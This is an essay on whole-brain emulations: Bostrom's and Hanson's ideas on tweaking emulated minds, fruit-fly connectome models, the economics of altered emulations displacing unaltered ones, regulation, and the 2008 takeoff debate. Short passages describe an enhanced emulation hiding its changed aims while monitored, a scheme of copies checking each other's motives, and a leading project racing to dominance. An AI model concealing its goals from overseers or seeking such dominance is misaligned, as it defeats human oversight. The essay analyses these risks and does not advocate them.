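In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposes using similar tweaks to make ems safer. Programmers who build a very capable artificial mind from scratch have to specify the values they want it to have, and he thinks that writing these out in code is hopelessly difficult. An em already has a person's values, so its makers could start with somebody decent and then adjust the em's inherited motives with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs.

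He points out that drugs can already do this to a limited extent. MDMA may temporarily increase empathy, and oxytocin may increase trust, although he notes that both effects vary a lot with the person and situation. He expects future drugs to be more specific and predictable. Ems should speed up their development, because experimenters could control the conditions and reach every part of the brain directly. Alexander gives much the same reasons for expecting employers to turn ems into obsessive workers.

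Bostrom warns that ems could become superintelligent before anyone had properly tested or adjusted their motives. This could happen if work on making ems more intelligent went ahead while experiments on their motives slowed. Experimenting on the motives of emulated people raises ethical problems that a consent form may not settle, so regulators or the researchers' own scruples might slow this research. Restrictions might also put the least scrupulous teams in the lead.

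He suggests a way to check enhancements that might corrupt an em's motives. Suppose 1,000 copies of Ruth work on a project and the firm has a tweak that makes her cleverer. It gives the tweak to ten of them, and the other 990 study the results, since they would know better than any psychiatrist what Ruth was like before. If they are satisfied that the ten still want what Ruth wants, the 990 can have the tweak too. If not, the ten get no further enhancements and no part in important decisions.

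Bostrom acknowledges that the tests might miss something. The firm could check the tests only on minds of ordinary ability, but would have to rely on them for minds beyond that range. An altered Ruth might also hide her new aims while she knew the others were watching. Smaller steps and longer trials would reduce the risk, but a firm racing competitors might not take the time.

*Superintelligence 22*, a reading-group post about this part of the book, questions whether any drug could be precise enough. A very powerful mind might do great harm if its idea of human happiness were even slightly wrong. Anyone who could design a virtual drug to correct such an error would already understand values well enough to have nearly solved the original problem. An employer has an easier task, since it only needs Ruth to care about the code until the working day ends, and can go back to the saved copy if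 she doesn't.

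## Whether an emulated brain could be re-engineered without being understood

To make Ruth much better at her job, technicians would probably have to alter her brain in ways no doctor has tried, without a theory of how she thinks. In 2016, Hanson and Rafal Smigrodzki argued on the Extropy mailing list about whether this could work. Smigrodzki had spent a few years looking for genes that help wire part of the brain, but had not found them.

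### The argument between Smigrodzki and Hanson

In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines somebody receiving dozens of tangled, decades-old financial programs that do similar jobs. They come only as object code, the instructions the machine runs, without the names and comments that help programmers read a program. Hanson thinks it would be very hard to work out from them what a financial program needs in general, and then write a clean one. He expects anyone trying to extract a general design from human brains to have the same trouble.

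Smigrodzki considers the comparison misleading, partly because programmers use a wide range of languages and structures, whereas ems would all be minor variations on one design. Hanson replied that nobody knows whether the different parts of a brain are even written in the same "language". Both could be right, because people could resemble each other closely even if each person's brain contained many dissimilar parts. This resemblance would help a firm sell other clans a change that had worked on Ruth, but it wouldn't help the firm find the change.

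Smigrodzki also pointed out that object code comes with no explanation, while whole scientific disciplines describe the brain. He expected those disciplines to be far more advanced by the time anyone could make an em. Hanson didn't respond to this. Smigrodzki's point is fair, but neuroscientists have to infer a circuit's purpose from what it does, whereas a programmer's comment records what the code is for.

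The disagreement about learning matters more. Programmers wrote the financial programs line by line, whereas a brain organises itself. Smigrodzki argues that a few principles, applied to generic tissue and whatever signals reach it, produce the enormous detail of an individual mind, so an engineer would only need to learn the principles. Hanson replies that plenty of software also learns from data, and that old statistical programs would be just as hard to untangle as old financial ones. He also thinks the brain may need masses of detail besides the principles to work.

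They had discussed some of this three months earlier, when Hanson said that even 100 megabytes of tangled code could take a very long time to figure out. Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, compared the brain to AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go. He expected a description of AlphaGo's learning method to be many times shorter than one of the program after millions of games. In a later message, he guessed that the genetic difference between chimpanzee and human intelligence might fit into nine kilobytes, about a few pages of text. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* also treats the brain as a general learning system, and notes that some artificial neural networks develop internal patterns similar to those in the corresponding areas of the cortex. The success of large neural networks since then has made it more plausible that a simple method can produce a great deal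 of ability.

But somebody who knew how AlphaGo learned could train a stronger player from scratch and still not know which numbers in the finished network to change by hand to improve its endgame. Similarly, a firm that knew the brain's learning principles might be able to train a new mind, but it wouldn't know which of Ruth's connections to edit.

Smigrodzki thought that only the cortex and parts of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath it, were highly modular. He called the midbrain and the structures below it "non-modular, spaghetti-like". Hanson replied that even a small tangled part could take a long time to replace. Smigrodzki agreed, but thought the tangled parts had little to do with intelligence.

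They matter a good deal for motivation, though. Many of the cells that release dopamine are in the midbrain, and the brainstem helps control sleep and alertness. On Smigrodzki's account, Ruth's reasoning would therefore be easier to redesign than her drives. An employer might not mind, since someone could turn an existing drive up or down without working out how it is wired.

### Why old programs are hard to improve

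Programmers can edit every bit of an old program, but its parts depend on each other in ways nobody remembers. Before 2000, for example, many programs stored the year as two digits. Adding two digits was easy, but programmers spent years finding the other code that relied on the old format.

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly this gets worse. Suppose that each change to a program forces, on average, r further changes elsewhere, and each of those forces another r. The total number of changes is

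1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, one improvement takes two changes in all. At 0.9 it takes ten, and at 0.99 it takes a hundred. If r reaches 1, the repairs may never end. Programmers keep r low by making programs modular, but every hurried patch tends to add dependencies and raise it. A program can therefore seem manageable for years and then become almost impossible to improve.

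In a later Overcoming Bias essay, *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson calls this process "rot". He points out that programmers keep writing similar systems from scratch, so most code in use today isn't an edited version of the first code that did the job. They can also reorganise a rotten program without changing what it does, which helps but is expensive.

Programmers give similar accounts. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias says that the developers of the video game Duke Nukem Forever built it on at least three different engines and had to redo most of their work each time. Another, commenting on Hanson's essay, says that programmers very rarely edit code that another program has generated, and instead change the original description and generate the code again. These comments are informal evidence of what programmers find practical, and AI may make such work much faster, on programs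 and perhaps on brains.

Neither remedy would work on Ruth. Rewriting her from scratch would require creating a mind without copying one, which Hanson assumes people still can't do. Regenerating her would require growing a brain from altered genes and giving it the same forty-odd years of experience.

Another obstacle, Hanson writes in the same essay, is that brains don't separate memory from processing as computers usually do. On a computer, a user can delete a file without affecting the program that opened it. Smigrodzki expects ems to keep their most important memories and attitudes and "flush away cruft", but the connections that store one of Ruth's useless memories may also help her do something useful.

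Other parts of the essay make the comparison with legacy software less discouraging. Hanson argues that evolution could never start again from scratch, because extra brain tissue takes up space and uses energy, so it had to keep reorganising what was already there. He thinks this made brains less modular than software but better integrated, slower to rot and more tolerant of local damage. He made a weaker claim about modularity to Smigrodzki, saying only that nobody knows brains to be more modular than software.

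If he is right, a brain would be harder to rearrange than a program but better able to recover from a clumsy change. Somebody who loses speech after a stroke can often relearn some of it, while an ordinary program can't adapt to the loss of a deleted function. Technicians could make a rough alteration to Ruth and let her brain adjust, which nobody can do with old financial software, but the result would depend on how well an adult brain adapts.

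### What injuries and implants show about modularity

Hanson and Smigrodzki both accept that the brain has distinct parts. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of an April 2016 conversation, Hanson described it as many modules with differing structures. He sees this as a reason to expect slow progress, since researchers would have to work out each structure separately. He and Smigrodzki disagree about whether people could change one part without disrupting the others.

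Smigrodzki draws much of his evidence from brain injuries. Damage to one area of the cortex can take away a person's ability to do arithmetic, find their way around or recognise objects, while leaving most other abilities intact. A small injury to the brainstem can take away movement or sensation without affecting thought. A larger one can cause unconsciousness, but he compares this to unplugging AlphaGo, which needs a power supply even though the power supply doesn't choose its moves.

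An operation in 1953 showed how separate brain functions can be, and how hard it is to predict which parts of the brain they depend on. A surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, who had severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison had fewer seizures and his intelligence was normal, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events, which the surgeon hadn't expected.

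The timing of the damage also matters. Smigrodzki says that large injuries to an adult's cerebellum, at the back of the brain, impair thinking in general, but that people born without one think more or less normally. Doctors have reported delayed speech and learning difficulties in some people born without one. He concludes that the cortex can learn to work without the cerebellum. That may be true of a brain that has never had one, but Ruth's brain has relied on hers for more than forty years, so deleting it would be like the adult injury.

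Something similar happens when surgeons remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe seizures. Many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school, although they lose sight on one side and fine control of one hand. Adults who lose the half that handles language usually recover much less speech. The children's recovery shows that a growing brain can move a function elsewhere, not that people can swap its parts. It also suggests that brains have spare capacity, but Ruth could use hers this way only if technicians could make her brain as flexible as a child's.

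Smigrodzki's example of a brain-machine interface comes closer to replacing a part. A few hundred electrodes record brain activity, and software turns it into limb movements, bypassing the cerebellum, the spinal cord and some structures in between. Hanson objected that this one fact doesn't show that the brain is more modular than most software.

Such interfaces are limited evidence that a brain could be re-engineered without being understood, because engineers know what the software should produce. They ask the person to attempt or imagine various movements, and the software learns which patterns of activity go with each one, so nobody needs to know how the brain plans them. Engineers also know the correct output for a cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve. Both devices work near the edge of the nervous system, and neither fully matches the part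 it replaces. But nobody could say what the correct output would be for a circuit active midway through one of Ruth's thoughts about a bug.

### Disabling, adjusting and improving

Most evidence from injuries is about disabling a function. To disable one in an em, a technician only needs to know roughly where it is and to accept losing whatever else depends on the same tissue.

Readers commenting on one of Hanson's posts at Overcoming Bias quote him as suggesting that human brains have much spare capacity, and that people could "probably go far" by throwing away brain modules an emulation doesn't need for its job. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody could usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks, because removing whole modules is a redesign. One reader asks whether an emulation with many modules missing would still be an emulation. Another expects productive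 emulations to lose the modules that people use to compete for status or enjoy stories, and thinks Hanson should therefore expect them to behave less like normal humans.

The incentive would be to spend less on hardware. A commenter on another Overcoming Bias post argues that a corporation would remove half of an em's brain as soon as it could do so without losing more than half of its work. Suppose a smaller Ruth needs 50 per cent of the computing and does 60 per cent of the work. Two of her would cost the same to run as one complete Ruth and do 120 per cent of the work. This assumes that two weaker engineers can replace one good one, which is reasonable for routine fixes but probably wrong for a bug that only the complete Ruth could understand.

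Adjusting a function requires more knowledge, because the technician has to find something that controls its strength and know which way to change it. Differences between people help. Some people need less sleep or are more patient than others, so a technician who adjusted these traits in Ruth could stay within the range already found in working brains.

To improve a function beyond that range, somebody has to find and recognise an arrangement that works better than the one evolution and experience produced. Injuries offer almost no guidance, because they can show that a region is necessary for arithmetic but not how to build a better one. Researchers have begun to attempt all three kinds of change in models of animal brains, where they can alter any cell and sometimes compare the result with a living animal.

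### What happens when researchers alter a model of a fly's brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled about 127,400 neurons from a fruit fly's central brain as simple cells that fire at a threshold. The number of synapses between two cells sets how strongly they are connected, and the chemical that the sending cell probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the other. The model has only one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse.

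The researchers first stimulated the cells that taste sugar, and a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the neuron fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

Next they activated 106 types of cell, one at a time, in the model and in living flies, using light to switch on the living cells. The model correctly predicted whether the flies would extend the proboscis for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types made living flies do so, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92. The model's results for those 14 are more informative: it identified ten of them, with one false alarm.

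The model was less accurate at predicting the effects of silencing cells. Earlier experiments had found five types of cell that flies need to start feeding on sugar. In the model, only three of these types reduced the motor neuron's firing by more than 20% when silenced, and one other reduced it by a smaller amount.

Some of the errors probably arise because every cell in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting one often has no effect, whereas living cells are already active and can be quietened. Another error probably arose because the model leaves out neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that the type of cell involved seems to use.

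These errors illustrate a wider problem, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as too little data about what happens when researchers interfere with a brain. Suppose cells A and B always fire together, and a third cell receives 10 units of signal from them. A model in which A supplies 8 units and B supplies 2 will match every recording, and so will a model in which each supplies 5. If somebody silences A, the third cell receives 2 units in the first model and 5 in the second. An em could therefore behave exactly like Ruth until somebody changed it, and then respond differently from how her biological brain would have. The firm could still learn by experiment what a tweak does to the em, but it could rely less on what doctors know about people.

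Later researchers added the nerve cord and a body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 172,433 cells from one female fly, built without fitting its settings to the task. The researchers tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies was already known, and seven passed every test. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of its target's incoming connections. One failure involved an electrical connection missing from the wiring diagram, and the pathway worked once the researchers added a substitute by hand.

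They then put the network in a simulated body and let it walk through arenas containing 32 sources of a smell. The intact fly reached about 30 on average. When the researchers removed the mushroom body, a region that flies use to learn about smells, the fly reached about three. When they shuffled the wiring but kept the number of connections each cell had, it reached about six.

A month later, *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) showed that these results reveal less about the brain than they seem to. The simulated fly turns towards a smell because of a rule the researchers wrote by hand. The network contributes only one number to the turn, which represents how attractive the smell is. When Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment, the intact fly reached about 23 sources. With the rule switched off, it did no better than a fly walking at random. When he fixed the number at a positive value, flies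 with shuffled wiring or no mushroom body did about as well as the intact one.

Minnick and colleagues had found something similar. Fixing the number restored a damaged fly's ability to reach the smell, and they acknowledge that their experiments test only what the wiring supplies to the rule. An employer could make the same kind of mistake about Ruth. If her virtual office corrected her typing errors and reminded her of her appointments, she might keep producing good work after a change damaged her memory.

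A trained interface could hide even more. Minnick and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained the software between them. The body walked like a fly. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes using a fly's wiring as the design for a simulated body's controller. Such methods may perform well, but walking successfully doesn't by itself show that the controller works the way the animal's brain does.

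Minnick and colleagues also made a change very like a tweak. In a living fly, a smell activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, which represent smells in the mushroom body. In the model, it activated 68 per cent, and many of these cells kept firing after the smell had gone. The researchers weakened one class of connection to 15 per cent of its original strength, and the share of active cells fell to a median of about 7 per cent across eight smells.

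The tweak also improved the model's ability to learn. The researchers had it learn to avoid a smell by weakening certain connections whenever the smell came with a punishment signal. Before the tweak, the simulated fly learned to avoid the smell even if the punishment arrived when no smell was present. Afterwards it learned only when the two came together, as a living fly does. (The hand-written rule still turned the learned dislike into movement.)

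This is the most encouraging of the fly results for anyone who hopes to improve Ruth by adjusting her settings. One change to one class of connection corrected a serious fault, and nobody needed a complete theory of the fly's brain to find it. But the researchers were making the model more like a living fly, and others had already measured how many cells respond in living flies. No such measurements exist to guide someone trying to make Ruth a much better engineer.

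The same experiments show why testing one change at a time can mislead. Eleven types of cell helped to cause the excess activity. Silencing one of these types alone reduced the share of active Kenyon cells from 68 to 50 per cent, and silencing any of the other ten alone made almost no difference. Silencing all eleven together left 3 per cent active, whereas adding up the separate effects would predict about 40 per cent. A firm that tested such changes on Ruth one at a time would have discarded most of them as useless.

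Muñoz Arias found a function that no single type of cell controlled. In his model of a male fly, signals from the halteres, small balancing organs behind the wings, help drive the flight muscles. Removing the output of one relay reduced the firing of the muscles' motor neurons by 16 per cent, and removing three together reduced it by 31 per cent. Removing a different, inhibitory relay increased it by 37 per cent. In the model of a female fly, the halteres produced little or no such drive. This difference came from the wiring, though some of the other differences between the two models came from gaps in the data. The result fits Shulman's expectation that some tweaks wouldn't transfer between clans.

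In both flies, simple functions such as extending the proboscis or resisting a push on a leg came directly from the wiring. The leg reflex still worked in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles. Walking on six legs and stable flight didn't emerge, so Muñoz Arias had to add controllers designed by engineers. Researchers currently have to add by hand some of the coordination they would need to understand before they could improve it.

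Work on other animals is no further along. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes observing and controlling every cell in a brain and building a model from the results, starting with the worm C. elegans, which has 302 neurons. Minnick and colleagues note that signals in the living worm don't spread as expected from its wiring. For mice, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports a wiring diagram of part of the visual cortex. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping the whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for the images and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check them.

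### Would an altered mind break?

Living brains tolerate a great deal of damage, but evolution made them robust only to the problems that animals met, such as ageing, injury and unfamiliar surroundings. Their robustness therefore doesn't show that ems would tolerate a great deal of alteration. A technician could instantly make one kind of receptor twice as effective throughout Ruth's brain by changing one number. No animal ever met that change, so evolution didn't prepare her brain to cope with it.

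The effect of damage on the simulated fly depended heavily on which neurons were removed. Minnick and colleagues found that the fly still reached an average of 2.5 out of three smell sources after they removed 20 per cent of its neurons at random. When they removed only the 1 per cent with the most connections, it reached none. Ageing kills scattered cells, somewhat like random removal, while a deliberate edit can affect whichever cells the editor chooses. The comparison is rough because losing the most connected cells mostly stopped the fly's legs from working, and the model couldn't rewire itself as a living brain might.

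Changes to character are more worrying than outright failure because they may be harder to notice. Drugs that imitate dopamine help people with Parkinson's disease move, but some who take them begin to gamble compulsively. A tweak that improved Ruth's concentration might likewise make her reckless or indifferent to other people while her code looked as good as ever.

The usual reply is that a fragile mind would only mean more failed attempts, because the firm could go back to a saved copy, as Alexander proposes in the Slate Star Codex review. The attempts would also be quick. Smigrodzki says it takes between six months and a couple of years to alter a mouse, observe the effects and start again, while somebody changing a program may see the first results in five minutes. He puts the difference in time and cost at about a factor of 10,000. He was pessimistic about neuroscience only for the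 period before researchers could experiment on brain circuits in computers, which ems would let them do.

Backups let the firm undo damage that somebody notices, but they don't help it find combinations of changes that work. Suppose 20 tweaks have each passed a trial, and any two of them have a 1 per cent chance of doing harm together. There are 190 pairs, so the chance that all 20 are compatible is 0.99 to the power of 190, or about 15 per cent. For 50 tweaks, with 1,225 pairs, it is about one in 220,000. The firm could look for a smaller set that worked, but the more it had already changed, the harder it would be to add anything new. Ruth's brain would begin to resemble the old programs Hanson describes, as the technicians' patches made it more tangled.

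A failed copy would still be useful, because technicians could run it beside an unaltered Ruth, give both the same bug to fix, and find the first cell whose activity differed. Neuroscientists have never been able to do this with a person. The technicians would learn a little about how her brain works from each failure, so although they began by altering it blindly, they would gradually come to understand it.

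## Whether altered ems would displace unaltered ones, and how soon

Even if most alterations failed, a rare success could spread through most of the population, because a firm can copy an altered em as easily as any other. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that copies of a single em would take over a whole industry if somebody improved it even a little, for example so that it did the same work with 10 per cent less computing.

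### How a small saving could drive out rivals

Suppose the hardware for one of Ruth's working days costs 100, and competition has pushed her daily wage down to 101. Hardware for an altered Ruth costs only 90 a day. If she charges 91, she keeps the same profit of 1 and undercuts the unaltered Ruth by 9.9 per cent. The unaltered Ruth can't match that price, because it wouldn't cover her hardware.

The size of the advantage depends on how close wages are to the cost of hardware. McCluskey, reviewing Hanson, asks whether em wages would be 1 per cent above subsistence or 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, Ruth earns 150, and an altered copy who kept the same profit could undercut her by only 6.7 per cent. If wages were four times the cost of hardware, the top of Hanson's range, the copy could undercut her by only 2.5 per cent. Either way, the unaltered Ruth could match the lower price and still pay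 her rent. Ems with a comfortable margin could therefore refuse an alteration they disliked, at least until competition from new copies removed that margin.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 post in which Shulman describes how less productive ems would lose their hardware. In his example, millions of em programmers, all copies of one woman, Alice, live in a Google server farm and specialise in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of a man called Bob, who know the new language, offer to do the work for less, and the Alices can no longer afford their hardware. Shulman expects wave after wave of such evictions, because even slightly more productive ems could outbid others for machines.

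The Bobs win because of their training, but Alices with a useful tweak would drive out the other Alices in the same way. The Alice clan would survive and might even grow while its unaltered members disappeared, so counting the surviving clans would not reveal the change.

### What would slow the spread

The earlier trial of 1,000 tweaks used nearly 800,000 copies of Ruth for one working day each. If it found a tweak that raised productivity by 1 per cent, a clan with a million working copies would gain 10,000 days' work every day and make up the labour used in the trial in about 80 subjective days, or under two hours of clock time at Ruth's speed. A firm with only 1,000 copies would need more than 200 subjective years. The labour needed for research would therefore do little to stop the biggest clans, which do most of the work in Hanson's scenario, from looking for tweaks.

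Even if a search for tweaks would pay for itself, other uses of the money might earn more. A firm could use the same computing to teach Ruth about a new family of chips, test different teams, or do paid work, and a sensible firm would start with whatever earned most. But at 1,000 times human speed, a large clan could try all of these within a calendar day, so better uses of the money would mostly delay the search for tweaks rather than prevent it.

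Copying by rivals is a more serious obstacle. Shulman points out that firms would have a greater incentive to pirate an improved em than any present-day program, because labour would make up much more of their costs than software does now. Even without piracy, an improved em that copied herself as often as she could would push wages down until most of the benefit went to customers. The commenter on Overcoming Bias suggests a licence fee of 5 per cent of each altered em's wages. She would then have to earn at least 94.7 to cover the fee and the 90 her hardware costs, which still undercuts anyone who needs 100. A clan whose members trusted one another could also agree to limit its numbers, as Shulman suggests, and keep the profit without going to court.

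If inventors can't protect their tweaks from piracy, fewer people will look for new ones, but everyone will soon be using any that are found.

Differences between jobs might protect unaltered ems for longer. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a later blog post, Hanson argues that an old technology lasts when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies from one use to another. He uses this to explain why asphalt carries nearly all traffic, while people still walk and build in wood. He was writing about computers replacing human brains, but the argument applies equally to tweaks. If a tweak raised output by 2 per cent on average, and the gain varied between jobs with a standard deviation of 4 per cent, the unaltered Ruth would still be better in about 31 per cent of jobs. If the average gain were 10 per cent, she would be better in fewer than 1 per cent.

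### Whether small gains add up

Everything so far assumes that someone finds a worthwhile tweak. Suppose technicians think of 1,000 tweaks whose effects on productivity follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent. About half would lower productivity, and the best would probably raise it by about 0.32 per cent, which is too little to matter in most jobs.

Searching through more candidates helps little, because extreme values on a bell curve are so rare. The best of 10,000 would be worth about 0.39 per cent, and the best of a million about 0.49 per cent.

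The advantage is much larger if the firm can use all the helpful tweaks together. There are about 500, worth 0.08 per cent each on average, so the total is about 40 per cent if their effects add up. An unaltered Ruth couldn't compete with that in any ordinary job.

But tweaks may interfere with one another. Suppose that each pair of tweaks in the same brain lowers productivity by a small fixed amount on average, and that the firm adds the best tweaks first and stops when the next one would reduce productivity overall. The table shows the result.

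| How the tweaks combine | Tweaks the firm would use | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only one works at a time | 1 | 0.32 per cent |
| Each pair costs 0.01 percentage points | About 21 | About 3 per cent |
| Each pair costs 0.001 percentage points | About 120 | About 13 per cent |
| The effects simply add up | About 500 | About 40 per cent |

Interference far too small for anyone to notice in a single pair is enough to remove two thirds of the benefit. Hanson's forecast that the stock of feasible tweaks would keep growing without adding much value fits the upper rows. Alexander's forecast needs something like the last, or else a few tweaks that are much stronger than a bell curve would allow. (Some combinations could even do more than the sum of their parts, as in the simulated fly.)

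The bell curve for gains from tweaks is a guess. In the 2008 debate, Hanson suggested that the scope of insights roughly follows a power law, with many that help with a few problems and a few that help with a great many. If the gains from tweaks also followed a power law, a longer search would keep finding much better tweaks. Under one common type of power law, if ten times as many tweaks were tested, the best one found would be about three times as strong.

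Detecting small gains would also take many copies. By the formula for trials on copies, a firm would need about 61,000 copies in each group to detect a gain of 0.08 per cent, and more than 120 million to test 1,000 tweaks this way. A clan with a million working copies could still make up for the testing in less than a subjective year if the gains added up to 40 per cent.

These percentages don't measure how much Ruth would change as a person. A tweak that made her indifferent to her sister might raise her output by 0.3 per cent, and so might one that slightly steadied her hands. Competition would favour both equally. Ems could therefore become very unlike people for quite modest gains in output, or become much more productive through changes that nobody would notice in conversation.

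### What law, consent and conscience could prevent

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2016) asks how ethical concerns should shape policy while the technology is still in development. He proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with living ones. He told Live Science that even those who doubt that emulated people feel anything or deserve rights should assume that they do, because an em's suffering would be as bad as a human's.

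If the law took that view, a trial of 1,000 tweaks on copies of Ruth would be a medical experiment on hundreds of thousands of people. Shulman thinks this kind of research depends on being free to delete failed copies. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's warning that a ban on switching off damaged emulations could leave society with many emulated "patients" who need a lot of resources and have no realistic prospect of a cure.

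The cost of caring for them depends on how fast they run. Suppose 1 per cent of the 390,000 copies who received a tweak were left permanently ill, and the law entitled each of these 3,900 patients to another 40 subjective years. Running them at Ruth's usual speed would take about 220 times as much computing as the whole trial. But Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to her speed, so at ordinary human speed all 3,900 patients together would need less hardware than four working Ruths. Gizmodo asks whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. Giving patients a right to human speed would barely slow the research, but it might stop if they had a right to run as fast as other ems.

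Requiring consent would block fewer experiments on ems than it does on hospital patients. Hanson writes in Overcoming Bias that copies can agree to the terms of their lives before they exist, including that a life will end when the em can no longer pay for it. Ruth could likewise agree on Monday that 1,000 copies of her will receive an untested tweak on Tuesday, and each copy would remember agreeing. When Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that Hanson was describing a completely unethical process, Hanson replied that experimenting on a willing em, or on oneself, was not obviously wrong.

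A copy of Ruth might still change her mind later, and altering what she wants could remove her wish to withdraw. Even if a million Ruths refuse and only one accepts, the firm can copy the one who accepts. The others remain free to refuse, but they then have to compete with her copies for hardware, so refusing protects them only while they can afford that hardware.

Moral objections are also unlikely to stop every clan. Suppose each of the 1,000 leading clans independently had a 99 per cent chance of rejecting some profitable but degrading tweak. The chance that all of them would reject it is about one in 23,000, and on average ten would accept. Shulman thinks competition could force widespread use of alterations that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or changed values. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, similarly worries that unchecked evolutionary competition could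 keep producing intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating the kinds of life worth caring about.

Only a law that applied everywhere would remove that pressure. Hanson says strong global coordination could limit the copying of ems, but it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. In an earlier article that he quoted during the 2008 debate, he expected bans without "global and draconian enforcement" to create a huge black market.

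Shulman argues that when economies double in weeks, a country that allowed the most productive ems could soon acquire most of the world's economic and military power, so other countries might abandon their restrictions on altered ems. Suppose two economies start at equal size, and one doubles every 3 weeks using tweaks while the other bans them and doubles every 3.3 weeks. After a year, the first would be about three times as large. If tweaks shortened the doubling time by only 0.3 per cent, it would be about 4 per cent larger, and the second country could keep its ban without much sacrifice. Regulation would therefore be easiest to sustain if tweaks combined badly, but it would also have the least effect in that case.

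Ems might also make laws easier to enforce. Hanson suggests that temporary police copies could search private records, report only violations and then end, so that anything else they had seen would be lost. Shulman imagines a government with a loyal em watching every resident. It would regularly replace these watchers with fresh copies of the same saved state, so that their loyalties couldn't drift. Rival countries could send mixed teams of such inspectors into each other's territory. He recognises that the same system could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

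The inspectors couldn't prove that a firm had altered Ruth just by finding a difference between her and her original scan, because learning changes an em's connections too. If the firm had doubled one kind of receptor throughout her brain, the alteration would be obvious, because experience couldn't produce it. But a firm could pass off a subtler change as the result of a training course.

### Two clocks

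Altered ems could become the great majority within months. If the stock of hardware doubled every month, and owners put only altered ems on the new machines, those ems would occupy half of all machines after one month and 94 per cent after four, even if every unaltered em kept its old machine. If owners also replaced the unaltered ems on old machines, the change could take days.

For Ruth, running at 1,000 times human speed, one month would last about 82 subjective years and four months nearly 330. She could see altered colleagues become common during a long career and still retire before they were a large majority. The change might seem gradual to ems, even though most of it would happen within a few months of human time.

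Hanson's era lasts a year or two in calendar time but a millennium or two as ems experience it. The slow growth he expects in useful tweaks therefore has to be slow per subjective year. If a clan became just 0.1 per cent more productive each subjective year, it would be about 2.7 times as productive after 1,000 subjective years.

Human regulators would be too slow to respond to new tweaks. If ems ran a thousand times faster than humans, a parliament that debated a tweak for six months would reach its decision about 500 subjective years after the first em used it. Effective rules would have to be made by ems, who would be competing under them, or already be in force when the first ems arrived.

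### The argument about sudden takeoff

The market argument assumes many competing firms. In November 2008, Hanson, Shulman and Yudkowsky debated whether the first team to make ems could get so far ahead that it had no competitors left.

Hanson thought this unlikely. He expected the leading project to be at most about a year ahead, since there are probably few different ways to emulate a brain and news of a success would attract enormous investment. After that, most progress would come from thousands of small improvements, which leak from one firm to another. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. The team introduced the mouse and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never gained a dominant position.

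Shulman replied that ems would let a project multiply its own researchers. Once running an emulated engineer cost less than hiring a human one, a project could go from thousands of researchers to millions as fast as it could get computers. He described the result with a simple equation:

knowledge gained per year = h × e

Here h is the project's stock of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge is measured in years of research. It raises e because researchers find ways to run each em on less hardware.

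The outcome depends on how quickly efficiency (e) rises. In a project with 10,000 years of accumulated research and enough hardware for 10,000 emulated researchers, knowledge and e would both double about every eight months if e doubled whenever knowledge did. Ten times the hardware would cut that to 25 days. If e doubled only when knowledge quadrupled, it would rise by half its starting level each year with the original hardware. Shulman argued that steady growth requires a very particular relationship between knowledge and efficiency, and that a large increase in hardware could turn moderate progress into an explosion. He expected that either governments would seize the project and provide that hardware, or the project would raise the money discreetly, for instance by selling music and games made by ems.

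Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He argued that an owner who uses an em as a researcher gives up the income from renting it out, so owning ems gives no special advantage in improving them. Yudkowsky answered that the leading team would get its researchers at wholesale prices while everyone else paid retail. Shulman added that a team with a secret design would earn far more from research than its rivals, and would lose that advantage if it sold the design.

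Hanson's economics would be right if anyone could rent ems at the market price. Shulman was describing the period before there was a market, when only one team had ems that cost less than people. The length of that period matters a great deal, and Hanson's estimate of a one-year lead isn't reassuring, since the whole em era he describes might last no longer than that. The economist James Miller, who also took part, gave a better reason for calm. He guessed that the first em might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. A team with slow, expensive ems would spend much of its lead making them usable.

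Hanson expected projects to cut the cost of ems by several orders of magnitude, checking at each step that the em stayed sane. Yudkowsky's main objection was that anyone who could cut the cost by a factor of 1,000 without driving the em mad could also upgrade its mind. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than necessary, so most of the saving would come from removing it. That answer is reasonable if the detail is unnecessary. Once it is gone, any further saving has to come from changing the mind itself, and even the 10 per cent saving that the market argument starts from might mean removing something the person would miss.

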